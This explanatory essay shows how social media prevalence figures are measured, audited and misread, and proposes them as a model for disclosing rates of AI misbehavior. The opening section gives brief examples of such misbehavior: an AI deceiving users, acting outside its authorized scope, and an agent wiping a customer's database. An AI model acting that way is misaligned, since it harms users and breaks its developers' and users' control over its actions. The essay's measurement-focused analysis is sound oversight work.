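# Prevalence figures in social media transparency reports as a model for disclosing AI misbehavior

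## What a prevalence figure measures

Social media companies use "prevalence" to mean the estimated share of all content views in a given period that were views of rule-breaking content. Facebook published its first prevalence figures in May 2018 in a transparency report, a periodic publication of figures about rule-breaking and enforcement on a company's service. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still publishes them for Facebook and Instagram. Meta estimated in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that in the second quarter of 2026, 20 to 21 of every 10,000 content views on Facebook were views of content that violated its policy on violent and graphic content.

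Whether AI developers could do the same for AI misbehavior is an open question. AI misbehavior here means conduct by an AI system that breaks its developer's stated rules or its user's instructions, such as deceiving a user or acting outside its authorized scope. When a case becomes public, people outside the company cannot tell whether the fault is rare or common unless someone publishes a rate. For example, a news story about an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools) wiping a customer's database would be the same whether this happens once in ten million runs or once in a thousand.

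Public collections of AI incidents do not supply a prevalence figure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognize it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. A sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal English-speaking consumer has a good chance of being included. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where people speak another language may never appear, because no claimant has the money to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 AI incidents against companies' risk disclosures, lists a similar bias toward large English-speaking firms among its limitations.

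*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed agent failures and states explicitly that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. One independent research site supplied the largest block of records, and vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible. A company's long list of incidents may therefore reflect how openly it discloses failures more than how dangerous its agents are.

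### Four measures on an invented platform

Social media companies publish several figures that readers often confuse. A hypothetical platform illustrates the differences. It has 1,000 users who each view 100 posts in January, for a total of 100,000 views.

Fifty of January's posts break the platform's written rules. The platform removes 40 of them, so its count of items removed is 40. It finds 30 of those 40 before any user reports them, so its proactive rate is 75%. The 50 posts appear on users' screens 200 times, some of them before removal and some because the platform never notices them. Each appearance is a violating view, so prevalence is 200 divided by 100,000 total views, or 0.2%. At the end of the month the platform asks all its users whether they saw anything hateful or threatening, and 150 say yes, which gives a survey rate of 15%. The survey rate is the share of surveyed users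 who say they had a given experience in a given period, whether or not it broke a rule.

The 0.2% and the 15% describe the same month on the same service, but the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people. A user who looks at 100 posts has 100 chances to see a bad one, so a tiny share of views can reach a large share of users. The survey also picks up posts that upset people without breaking any rule, and it misses violating posts that people scrolled past without noticing.

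Three more months on the platform pull the measures apart.

| Month | What happens | Items removed | Proactive rate | Prevalence | Survey rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An ordinary month | 40 | 75% | 0.20% | 15% |
| February | Spammers post 400 copies of one link | 440 | 98% | 0.15% | 15% |
| March | One post that the platform misses spreads widely | 20 | 75% | 0.40% | 35% |
| April | The platform drops a rule against certain insults | 20 | 75% | 0.10% | 17% |

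In February removals rise elevenfold while prevalence falls, because the platform deletes the spam within minutes and hardly anyone sees it. The February example is based on one in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the guide that Facebook executives Schultz and Rosen wrote to accompany the first figures. In that example, spammers share the same malicious link in 10 million posts. Facebook spots the link, deletes the posts and reports an enormous spike in removals, although its detection has not improved. Readers can't tell from the spike whether people saw the spam a few times or many thousands of times.

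Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, the number of pieces of hate speech Facebook acted on rose from 22.1 million to 26.9 million, while the prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. (Content "acted on" usually includes posts that companies cover with a warning as well as posts they remove.) *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) attributes the two changes to different causes. Better detection in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese explained part of the rise in the count, while the fall in prevalence came mainly from changes to how Facebook ranked posts in News Feed. Ranking a post lower reduces its views but does not add it to the count.

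The opposite happened in early 2025, after Meta decided to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations and to require more confidence before removing anything. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter, and that the company acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that over the same quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. This matches the invented March only loosely, because Engadget's removal counts cover spam and hateful content, while the two rises in prevalence were in other categories. Meta reported that prevalence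 barely changed in most other categories while it acted on less content across a range of policies, which is also decent evidence that removals are a poor guide to what users see.

The proactive rate causes the most confusion, because it looks like a detection rate. Its denominator is the content that the platform acted on, so it leaves out violations that nobody found. In the invented January, the platform missed 10 of 50 violating posts. If it had missed 500, its proactive rate would still have been 75%. When Facebook reported in 2018 that its technology had flagged 38% of the hate speech it removed, the digital rights group EFF wrote that the company had detected only 38% of violating content. The figure could not show that, since nobody outside Facebook knew how much hate speech there was to detect. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*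 took a later drop in the proactive rate for bullying to mean that more users were seeing violating posts. That may have been so, but the rate also falls when a company chooses to wait for reports. The rate for bullying is low to begin with, because moderators often cannot tell an insult from a joke between friends, and because Meta sometimes requires a report from the person concerned before it will remove anything, as it explained on a press call about its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021).

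Facebook itself has warned against relying on the proactive rate. Its rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97% within a few years, yet Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked readers to judge the company by prevalence. Many of the figures reported in the press are still counts and proactive rates. According to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content*, Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them proactively. Readers cannot work out from these two figures how often users came across such material.

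In April, the last month in the table, prevalence and the survey rate move in opposite directions. The platform stops forbidding certain insults, so views of those insults no longer count as violating views and prevalence halves. Users see the insults slightly more often than before because the posts now stay up, so the survey rate rises slightly. Any prevalence figure depends on the company's rules. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025 to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned, as Engadget noted, and the campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD responded by surveying users. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) drew on a survey of 7,000 active users. Such a survey can detect harm that the new rules permit, but the respondents were primarily women and LGBTQ people, so their answers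 don't provide a rate for everyone on the service.

### Why a small rate can mean many events

A rate has to be multiplied by its denominator to give the number of events. If an AI system misbehaves in one message out of 10,000, and people exchange a billion messages with it every day, there are 100,000 cases a day. A person deciding whether to trust the system with a single task will care about the rate, while an agency that has to deal with the consequences will care about the daily total.

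The choice of denominator can make the same events look common or rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the rate of mistaken removals both as about one in ten of the pieces of content Meta removed and as less than one in 1,000 of all the pieces people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta put total production at "hundreds of billions" of pieces. Even if the total were only 100 billion, a rate just below one in 1,000 could mean almost 100 million mistaken removals.

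When usage grows, the number of cases can rise even as the rate of misbehavior falls. If use of the AI system doubles to two billion messages a day while the rate falls by a quarter, daily cases rise from 100,000 to 150,000. Something similar may be happening across the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and found usage rising substantially faster, which would mean that incident counts can rise while the rate per use falls. The estimate is rough, because the incident index combines realized harms, thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits, and the paper calls the index very noisy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes an epidemiological approach to the same problem, looking for a stand-in denominator in each domain to convert incident counts into rates.

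Neither a rate nor a count conveys how bad each event was. Facebook's head of analytics acknowledged this when the first figures came out. Schultz, in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, wrote the total impact of bad content as a product:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

He explained that views are relatively easy to count. The second factor, severity, was hard to measure because nobody can say by what percentage terrorist propaganda is worse than a picture of child abuse, so Facebook ranked categories of harm by urgency instead. Prevalence measures only views and counts all views within a category equally. A view of a nude photograph that someone posted of himself therefore counts as much as a view of one that a man posted to take revenge on a former partner, although Facebook would hurry to remove the second.

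An average over all views also does not show how the violating views were distributed among people. January's 200 violating views might have come from 200 different people or, in the extreme case, from two people who saw nothing else all month.

### How platforms came to publish prevalence

The first transparency reports covered government requests. In 2010 Google started to publish how often governments asked it for user data or for the removal of content, and its first edition showed more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*). Twitter followed in 2012. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, the practice spread quickly, from six companies in 2012 to more than 60 in 2015. Etsy, the online marketplace, was the first platform to report on how it enforced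 its own rules, in 2015. YouTube published its first enforcement report in April 2018, with the number of videos it had taken down and the share that automated tools had flagged. Facebook's report came a month later and added prevalence. For adult nudity in the first quarter of 2018, *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (Rosen, 2018) reported 21 million items removed, 96% of them found before a user reported them, and a prevalence of 7 to 9 violating views in every 10,000.

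Facebook preferred prevalence on the grounds that online content does harm by being seen. Some posts reach millions of people within minutes and others reach nobody, but a count of posts gives them all the same weight. Schultz rejected measuring how long a post stays online for the same reason, since a piece of hate speech with a million views in 10 minutes is far worse than one with 10 views in half an hour. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook compared the method to testing air for pollutants. Just as regulators sample air to work out what fraction of it is nitrogen dioxide, Facebook samples content views and has people label which ones showed content that broke the rules.

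Facebook listed four ways a violating post gets seen: the company detects it too late, review takes too long, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever detects or reports it. A sample of views captures all four, and Facebook observed that the last is sometimes a bigger cause than the delays that attract most attention. The best argument for measuring prevalence is that a sample of everything people saw can also turn up violations the company missed, while removal counts and proactive rates are based on what it found.

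The comparison with air is imperfect because an environmental regulator does not own the factory, while Facebook measured its own platform. It wrote the rules, drew the sample and employed the people who labeled it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies with transparency reports rarely give outsiders enough access to validate the figures.

AI developers would start from a similar position. The counterpart of content views is real-use traffic, meaning the conversations and agent runs of a deployed AI system, not test prompts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and businesses that deploy an AI system in their own products can collect data on it, while outsiders depend on what those companies make public. An outside researcher can write 10,000 test prompts and count the failures, but cannot see how often similar prompts come up in ordinary use. Some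 developers have published rates from their real-use traffic.

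## How Meta calculates its prevalence figure

Meta calculates a separate prevalence figure for each area of its rules, such as adult nudity or bullying, on Facebook and on Instagram. It bases each figure on a sample of content views, which people label as violating the rules or not.

Meta counts a view when content appears on a user's screen, so a user who scrolls past a post counts the same as one who stops to read it. Meta assigns the view to the whole post, even if it contains several photos, and records a view of a single photo when someone clicks to enlarge it. Reviewers check the entire post, including parts the user never saw. If the last of ten photos breaks the rules, someone who looked only at the first still adds a violating view.

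### Sampling the views

At a prevalence of 0.10%, reviewers would have to label about 1,000 randomly drawn views to find each violation. For some types of violation, Meta therefore uses stratified sampling. It divides views into strata and samples more heavily from those where violations are more likely. Meta gives the example of a violation that people see more often in Groups, Facebook's pages for communities, than in the main Feed.

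Sampling some parts of a service more heavily than others distorts the raw result, so the calculation has to weight each sampled view. Suppose a service has 10 billion views in a quarter, 5% of them in Groups, and reviewers label 100,000 views, half from Groups and half from everywhere else.

| | Groups | Everywhere else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 500 million | 9.5 billion | 10 billion |
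| Sampled views | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Violating views in the sample | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Views that each sampled view represents | 10,000 | 190,000 | |
| Estimated violating views | 8.1 million | 1.9 million | 10 million |

Dividing 10 million by 10 billion gives a prevalence of 0.10%. Ignoring the weights and dividing 820 by 100,000 would give 0.82%, about eight times the correct figure.

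The 95% range for this estimate runs from about 0.087% to 0.113%. A simple random sample of the same size would give a range of 0.080% to 0.120%, and reviewers would have to label about 227,000 randomly sampled views to get a range as narrow as the stratified one. Meta explains that if it repeated the measurement 100 times with different samples, it would expect the range to contain the true number 95 times.

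Meta's published ranges are often narrower than the one in the example. For violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported a range of 0.20–0.21%. A simple random sample would need nearly 800,000 labeled views to produce a range that narrow, even allowing for rounding at both ends. Meta's description of its method doesn't include sample sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the precision comes from the number of labels and how much from stratification.

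Stratification also gives some labels much more weight than others. In the example, each sampled view from outside Groups represents 190,000 views, so one mistaken label there moves the estimate as much as 19 mistaken labels in Groups.

### Upper limits for rare violations

Some violations are so rare that even a large sample contains hardly any. For these, Meta publishes an upper limit instead of an estimate. If the upper limit for terrorist propaganda is 0.04%, Meta is 95% confident that no more than 4 of every 10,000 views showed any.

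Meta's description does not include a formula for the upper limit, so this calculation uses the textbook one for a simple random sample. If a share p of all views are violating, the chance that a sample of n views contains no violating ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. A sample of 7,500 views with no violating ones therefore gives an upper limit of about 3/7,500, or 0.04%.

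If one of those 7,500 views had been of violating content, the upper limit would have been about 0.063%. Meta warns that its upper limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change on the platform, and one violating view in the sample can be enough to cause such a move.

An upper limit also depends on how many views the company labels. If it labels 75,000 views and finds no violations, the limit drops to 0.004%, even though users saw the same content as before. A falling limit is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the company also publishes its sample size.

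### What the figure leaves out

Meta samples surfaces (parts of the apps, such as Feed) that together carry more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, so up to a tenth of views are not covered. If prevalence were 0.10% on the sampled surfaces and 1% on a remaining tenth, the overall figure would be 0.19%. The real gap is probably smaller, but the published range does not rule out one this large, because it covers only the sampled surfaces. Meta also does not sample every surface for every type of violation.

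Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so threats sent by direct message don't count. It counts views of violent images from before it put them behind a warning cover. Meta samples in several languages and is confident that this gives a representative global estimate, though it enforces its rules in many more languages than it samples.

Meta uses a different denominator for the prevalence of fake accounts. It samples accounts that were active in the past month and labels each one as fake or genuine. The figure is the share of those accounts that are fake, regardless of whether anyone saw them.

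Meta (2026) told the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it could not provide a prevalence figure for misinformation in the way it does for content that violates its standards. Instead, it cited its work against fake accounts and covert influence networks, including action on about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter of 2025 and a proactive rate of 99.9%. The committee could not use either number to work out how much misinformation people saw.

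### How labeling mistakes move the figure

A bigger sample reduces sampling error but not labeling mistakes by reviewers. Meta acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes mark violations as harmless and harmless content as violating. To limit these mistakes, it may have two people label the same sample and a third decide if they disagree.

The third reviewer helps because harmless views outnumber violating ones by about a thousand to one, so even a low rate of wrong flags can greatly inflate the measured prevalence. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.10%, and each reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless views. One reviewer working alone would measure a prevalence of about 1.08%, more than ten times the true figure. If two reviewers label every view and a third breaks ties, a label is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake. If their errors are independent,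 together they catch about 90% of violations and wrongly flag about 0.03% of harmless views, giving a measured prevalence of about 0.12%. In practice their errors will often coincide, because all three can misread an unclear rule in the same way.

The general relation is:

measured prevalence = true prevalence × share of violations caught + (1 − true prevalence) × share of harmless views wrongly flagged

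Suppose true prevalence is 0.10% and reviewers catch 90% of violations, so correctly flagged violations make up 0.09% of views. If reviewers also wrongly flag 0.02% of harmless views, measured prevalence is about 0.11%. If that error rate rises to 0.05%, measured prevalence rises to about 0.14%, an increase of more than a quarter, even though nothing on the platform has changed. In a sample of a million views, the difference is about 300 more mistakes among 999,000 harmless views. The 95% range doesn't account for these mistakes because it is calculated as if every label were correct.

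Reviewers' mistakes can also make progress look smaller than it is. If the platform halved true prevalence to 0.05% while reviewers went on wrongly flagging 0.02% of harmless views, the measured figure would fall by only about 41%, from 0.11% to 0.065%.

Prevalence figures can depend heavily on how reviewers label the samples. Instagram's figures for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that prevalence "appeared to increase" because the company had improved reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labeled the samples.

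If the new labels are more accurate, the old figures were too low. The earlier reviewers must then have missed at least a third of the violating views in their samples, based on the midpoints of the two ranges and assuming that reviewers wrongly flagged very little. Alternatively, the training may have made reviewers stricter, so that they now flag more harmless images. Meta published no error rates with the figures, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. Meta could settle the question by having the retrained reviewers relabel samples from an earlier quarter and publishing both results.

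Meta had given the same explanation in its two previous reports. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and said that views of violating content had not increased. Meta presumably compared the old and new measurements to reach that conclusion, but it did not publish the comparison. In the third quarter, Meta attributed rises in nudity and graphic violence on both platforms, and in bullying on Facebook, largely to reviewer training and workflows. Given that explanation, Social Media Today found it hard to say whether the rises meant anything.

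Meta acknowledged in *Getting better at measurement* (2022) that any change to its policies, processes or methods changes its metrics, on top of any real trend. It also keeps a public log of errors, *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). One entry concerns graphic violence on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, which Meta first estimated at 0.05–0.06% of views and three months later revised to about 0.07%, outside the original range. Another describes a bug that let a small amount of irrelevant data into the prevalence samples. Meta fixed the bug in 2024 and judged that it had made no significant difference.

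### The latest figures

In the first half of 2026, prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. Meta reported that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and said this was because it had used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed to world events. On Instagram it rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%.

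On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content has roughly tripled since the end of 2024. Meta's explanations changed from one report to the next:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q2 2025 | Rose (no figure in the announcement) | Changes to reduce mistaken removals |
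| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Each explanation is plausible for its own quarter, but together they do not show how much more violence Facebook users saw in 2026 than in 2024. Part of the increase comes from a change in labeling, and Meta has not published how large that part is.

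Since the start of 2026, Meta has published these reports twice a year instead of every quarter, though it still breaks the data down by quarter. Meta said it made the change to match the timing of reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The title of each new edition names the half-year after the one its data covers. The post titled "H1 2026" contains the enforcement figures for the second half of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) accompanies those for the first half of 2026.

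In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The same day, Meta wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts remained in charge of measuring performance. Both statements could be true if, for example, a model labels the samples and people check some of its labels. In its overview of the figures for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with improving enforcement but does not explain what part AI played in the labeling.

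If the same model both removes posts and labels the samples, measured prevalence can be too low. A post that the model fails to recognize as violating stays on the platform, and when a view of it is sampled, the model labels it harmless. If the model removed every violation it recognized before anyone saw it, measured prevalence would be close to zero regardless of how many violations it missed. Human labelers, or a model with different weaknesses, would catch some of what the first model missed. Without knowing who or what labeled the samples, outsiders cannot rule out that a change in labeling contributed to the reported fall in nudity on Facebook.

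### The January 2025 rule change

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to the terms of online services. The new rules allow users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue that women should not hold certain jobs in the military, the police or teaching. Meta also dropped bans on comparing groups of people to filth or disease and on denying that a group exists. Other bans remained, including those on Holocaust denial and blackface (Fortune, 2025).

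The new text should have lowered the prevalence of hateful conduct because views of newly permitted posts no longer count toward it, as with the invented platform's dropped rule. But in the same month, Meta decided to stop looking proactively for less severe violations, which should have raised prevalence because violating posts now stay up longer.

These two effects can cancel out. Suppose that 200 of every million views before January were of content that broke the hate speech rules, and that 75 of those 200 were of content that Meta now permits. Then enforcement weakens, and views of all this content grow by 60%. Views of content that would have broken the old rules rise from 200 to 320 per million. Of these, 120 are of content that is now permitted and 200 are of content that still breaks the rules, so Meta would report the same prevalence as before.

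The reported figures stayed nearly flat. In February 2025, Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) that it had so far seen no meaningful effect on prevalence. Prevalence also barely moved in the first full quarter, and a Meta spokesman later said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Removals of hateful content changed much more, falling 79% according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. The article also reported that Meta talking points before an Australian royal commission listed "immigrants are criminals" among the permitted statements.

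The digital rights group SMEX argued that figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable because Meta now measures prevalence against looser standards. This is correct for hateful conduct, and Meta could address it by labeling one sample under both sets of rules and publishing both results. SMEX was mistaken, however, in arguing that weaker enforcement leads Meta to detect fewer violations and so understate prevalence. Reviewers label a sample of views whether or not Meta's enforcement systems noticed the posts, so weaker enforcement should raise the figure.

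The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, studied nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of Congress from the six months before and after Meta changed its speech rules. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the researchers used AI to judge all the comments against Meta's current rules, so both periods were held to the same standard. Comments with violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

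Much of that increase came from a larger number of comments. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), the number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million after Meta began to recommend political content more actively. As a share of all comments, threats rose from 0.08% to 0.14% and hate speech from 0.31% to 0.54%, while bullying stayed at 0.71%. The rates of threats and hate speech therefore rose much less than their counts, which increased fourfold.

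Ynetnews also gives an accuracy of about 79% for the AI labels. This may be the share of flagged comments that people confirmed, in which case nobody knows how many violations the model missed. It can't be the share of all comments that the model labeled correctly, because a model that mislabeled 21% of them would have flagged hundreds of thousands in the first period alone.

*Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (Japan Today, 2026) reported CCDH's findings and the response from Meta's spokesman, who gave the statement about stable prevalence and added that the company could not address a report it had not seen in advance. His statement does not contradict the study, because CCDH counted comments on the pages of 100 American politicians, while Meta estimates a share of views across all of Facebook. Abuse of politicians could grow a good deal before it changed a worldwide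 average.

### The 2021 dispute over hate speech

Facebook had used prevalence to defend itself before. In November 2020 it published its first prevalence figure for hate speech, which was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of that year (Culliford, *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*). In October 2021 journalists reported on leaked documents in which Facebook employees estimated that the company acted on only a few percent of the hate speech on the platform. The leaked estimate looked like proof of deception because the public had mostly heard that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, it found over 97% before anyone reported it.

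Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He said the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. He also objected to judging the company by removals alone, because Facebook removes a post only when it is confident that the post is hate speech. When it is less sure, he said, it may show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from.

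Both sides could be right. Suppose a platform has 10 billion views a month and 100,000 posts containing hate speech, each with 100 views. Those posts get 10 million views in total, so prevalence is 0.10%. The company removes 4,000 of the posts, or 4%, and finds 3,880 of those before a user reports them, so its proactive rate is 97%. If it then changes its ranking so that each hateful post gets only 50 views, prevalence falls to 0.05%, while the removal rate stays at 4% and the proactive rate at 97%.

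*Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) had already attributed the fall in hate speech prevalence to better detection and to ranking changes in News Feed, which fits this account. Rosen's reply in October did not include Facebook's own estimate of the share of hate speech it acted on, so it did not refute the leaked estimate. Facebook could fairly say that its users were seeing less hate speech, but its critics could fairly object that most hateful posts could stay up where their targets might find them. A reader who knew only the 97% figure would not have realized this. By October, Facebook had promised that the accounting firm EY would audit its metrics.

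### YouTube, Snap and platforms without a rate

YouTube began publishing a similar measure, the violative view rate, in April 2021. The company samples video views, has reviewers check the videos against its rules, and reports a 95% confidence interval. Its first figure was 0.16–0.18% for the fourth quarter of 2020. This figure cannot be compared directly with Meta's 0.10–0.11% for hate speech a quarter earlier, because YouTube's rate covers its content rules together, while Meta gives a separate figure for each area. The two companies also count views differently, since people usually choose to watch a video, while a Facebook post only has to appear on the screen.

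Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has also reported a violative view rate since 2021, and put the rate at 0.08% for the second half of 2020. As of 2025, TikTok and Reddit still mainly reported how much content they removed, and published no regular estimate of the share of views that went to content that broke their rules.

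## What outside checks of platform figures found

Meta does not publish the views it samples or the labels its reviewers give them, so outsiders cannot recalculate a prevalence figure and have had to check the company's numbers in other ways. Meta commissioned two reviews, one by academics and one by accountants. Independent researchers and a newsroom tested other figures.

### The 2019 advisory group

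In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics from fields such as criminology, law and political science, to assess whether the metrics in its enforcement reports were accurate and meaningful. Facebook set the question and decided what the members saw, but agreed that they could publish their answer. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid each member a fixed fee before the assessment began, so the payment could not depend on the conclusions.

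Facebook gave the reviewers confidential information about how it wrote its rules, detected violations, and sampled and labeled views. They could also question the engineers and data scientists who built the metrics. But they had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures.

Plumb, Facebook's head of product policy research at the time, summarized the group's findings in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. By her account, the group found that the count of content acted on, the proactive rate and prevalence were reasonable ways to measure violations. It likened prevalence to crime statistics and suggested adding counterparts to other police figures, such as the number of offenders. It also judged Facebook's system for auditing its reviewers' accuracy to be well designed, "if executed as described". The members had heard how the system worked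 but had no data to show whether staff followed it.

The group made 15 recommendations, several of which anticipated later disputes. It asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts, and that it was looking for a workable measure. Meta has since given a rate for mistaken removals, but it published no accuracy rate for the labels behind Instagram's higher nudity figure in late 2025. The group also asked Facebook to account for rule changes when reporting its metrics. Facebook agreed this was important, but after Meta loosened its hate speech rules in 2025, it did not publish what prevalence would have been under the old rules.

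Another recommendation was for Facebook to estimate how much violating content existed and report the share it acted on. The leaked 2021 estimate that Facebook acted on only a few percent of hate speech was this kind of figure. The calculation requires knowing how many posts broke the rules, and Facebook's samples of views are a poor basis for estimating that.

Suppose a company samples 10,000 views out of a billion, so each sampled view represents 100,000 views. A sampled view of a post with a million views then represents a tenth of a post, while a sampled view of a post with only one view represents 100,000 posts. A single obscure post in the sample can therefore dominate the estimate, and posts that nobody saw cannot enter the sample. Facebook concluded that it would need a separate labeling effort and did not make this a priority. Its statistical objection was sound, but the decision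 left the public without the one number it needed to check the leaked estimate.

Facebook rejected the group's proposal to compare its reviewers' judgments with users' own understanding of the rules, because its research suggested that users often did not know the rules. It did start to report how much content people appealed and how much it restored. The group also wanted Facebook to release anonymized or aggregated data behind its metrics, and Facebook said it was exploring how to do this.

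### EY's assessment of one quarter

In May 2022 the accounting firm EY completed the audit that Facebook had promised. Meta commissioned it, and EY addressed its opinion to Meta's management and board. The opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*, along with the figures for the fourth quarter of 2021.

In this kind of engagement, the company's managers make a written assertion and the accountants gather evidence on whether it is fair "in all material respects". Meta's managers asserted that the company had effective internal controls (routines that prevent or catch errors) over how it prepared the report, and that it had calculated the quarter's metrics according to its own stated criteria. EY found both claims fairly stated.

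Meta's published list of the controls that EY assessed includes computing every metric at least twice, using the main measurement system and a separate script, and investigating any difference above 0.1%. A correct second script would catch a serious arithmetic mistake, such as forgetting the weights, which turned a prevalence of 0.10% into 0.82% in the earlier example of stratified sampling. But if reviewers had wrongly flagged hundreds of harmless views, both scripts would use those labels and produce the same wrong figure.

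EY said it gave no opinion on Meta's rules, on how Meta identified and labeled violating content, or on the appendix in which Meta describes how it samples views. It also cautioned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. For that quarter, Meta reported that 0.02–0.03% of views on Facebook were of hate speech. EY's opinion supports the claim that Meta calculated this range correctly from its labels, but it is not evidence that the labels were right, that the categories made sense or that views were the right denominator.

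EY's opinion also does not cover figures Meta chose not to publish. The tables EY examined list the prevalence of child sexual exploitation as "N/A" for both Facebook and Instagram.

It is unclear whether Meta has had the assessment repeated. EY warned against applying its conclusions to later periods, because controls can become inadequate as conditions change. Since 2021 Meta has rewritten its hate speech rules, retrained the reviewers who label its samples and started using AI to help measure prevalence, so EY's opinion on that one quarter offers little assurance about the 2026 figures.

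### Comparing figures that should agree

In *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), Robert Grimm, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, looked for numbers that companies or other organizations had published more than once and checked whether they matched. He needed no cooperation from the companies. Grimm had worked at Facebook as a software engineer in 2018 and 2019, though not on content moderation. Czech and US public grants supported the revised version of his paper.

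One of Grimm's comparisons uses reports of child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report such material, once they know of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Some companies publish how many reports they sent in a year, and NCMEC publishes how many it received from each company. In the first version of *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, Grimm reasoned that "every divergence is a true positive error", because two correct counts of the same reports must match.

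He softened this rule in the revised version. Two organizations that count millions of messages will make small mistakes, so he decided in advance to accept random differences of less than 1%. The revised paper covers seven companies and 27 pairs of annual counts. In 25 of the pairs the difference was below 5%, which exceeded his threshold but which he still considered reasonably small. These are some of the pairs, with each difference given as a percentage of the average of the two counts:

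| Company and year | Reports sent, according to the company | Reports received, according to NCMEC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2022 | 52,592 | 52,592 | 0% |
| Google, 2023 | 1,472,221 | 1,470,958 | −0.1% |
| Snap, 2023 | 691,225 | 713,055 | 3.1% |
| Pinterest, 2021 | 2,684 | 2,283 | −16.1% |
| Pornhub, 2020 | 4,171 | 13,229 | 104.1% |

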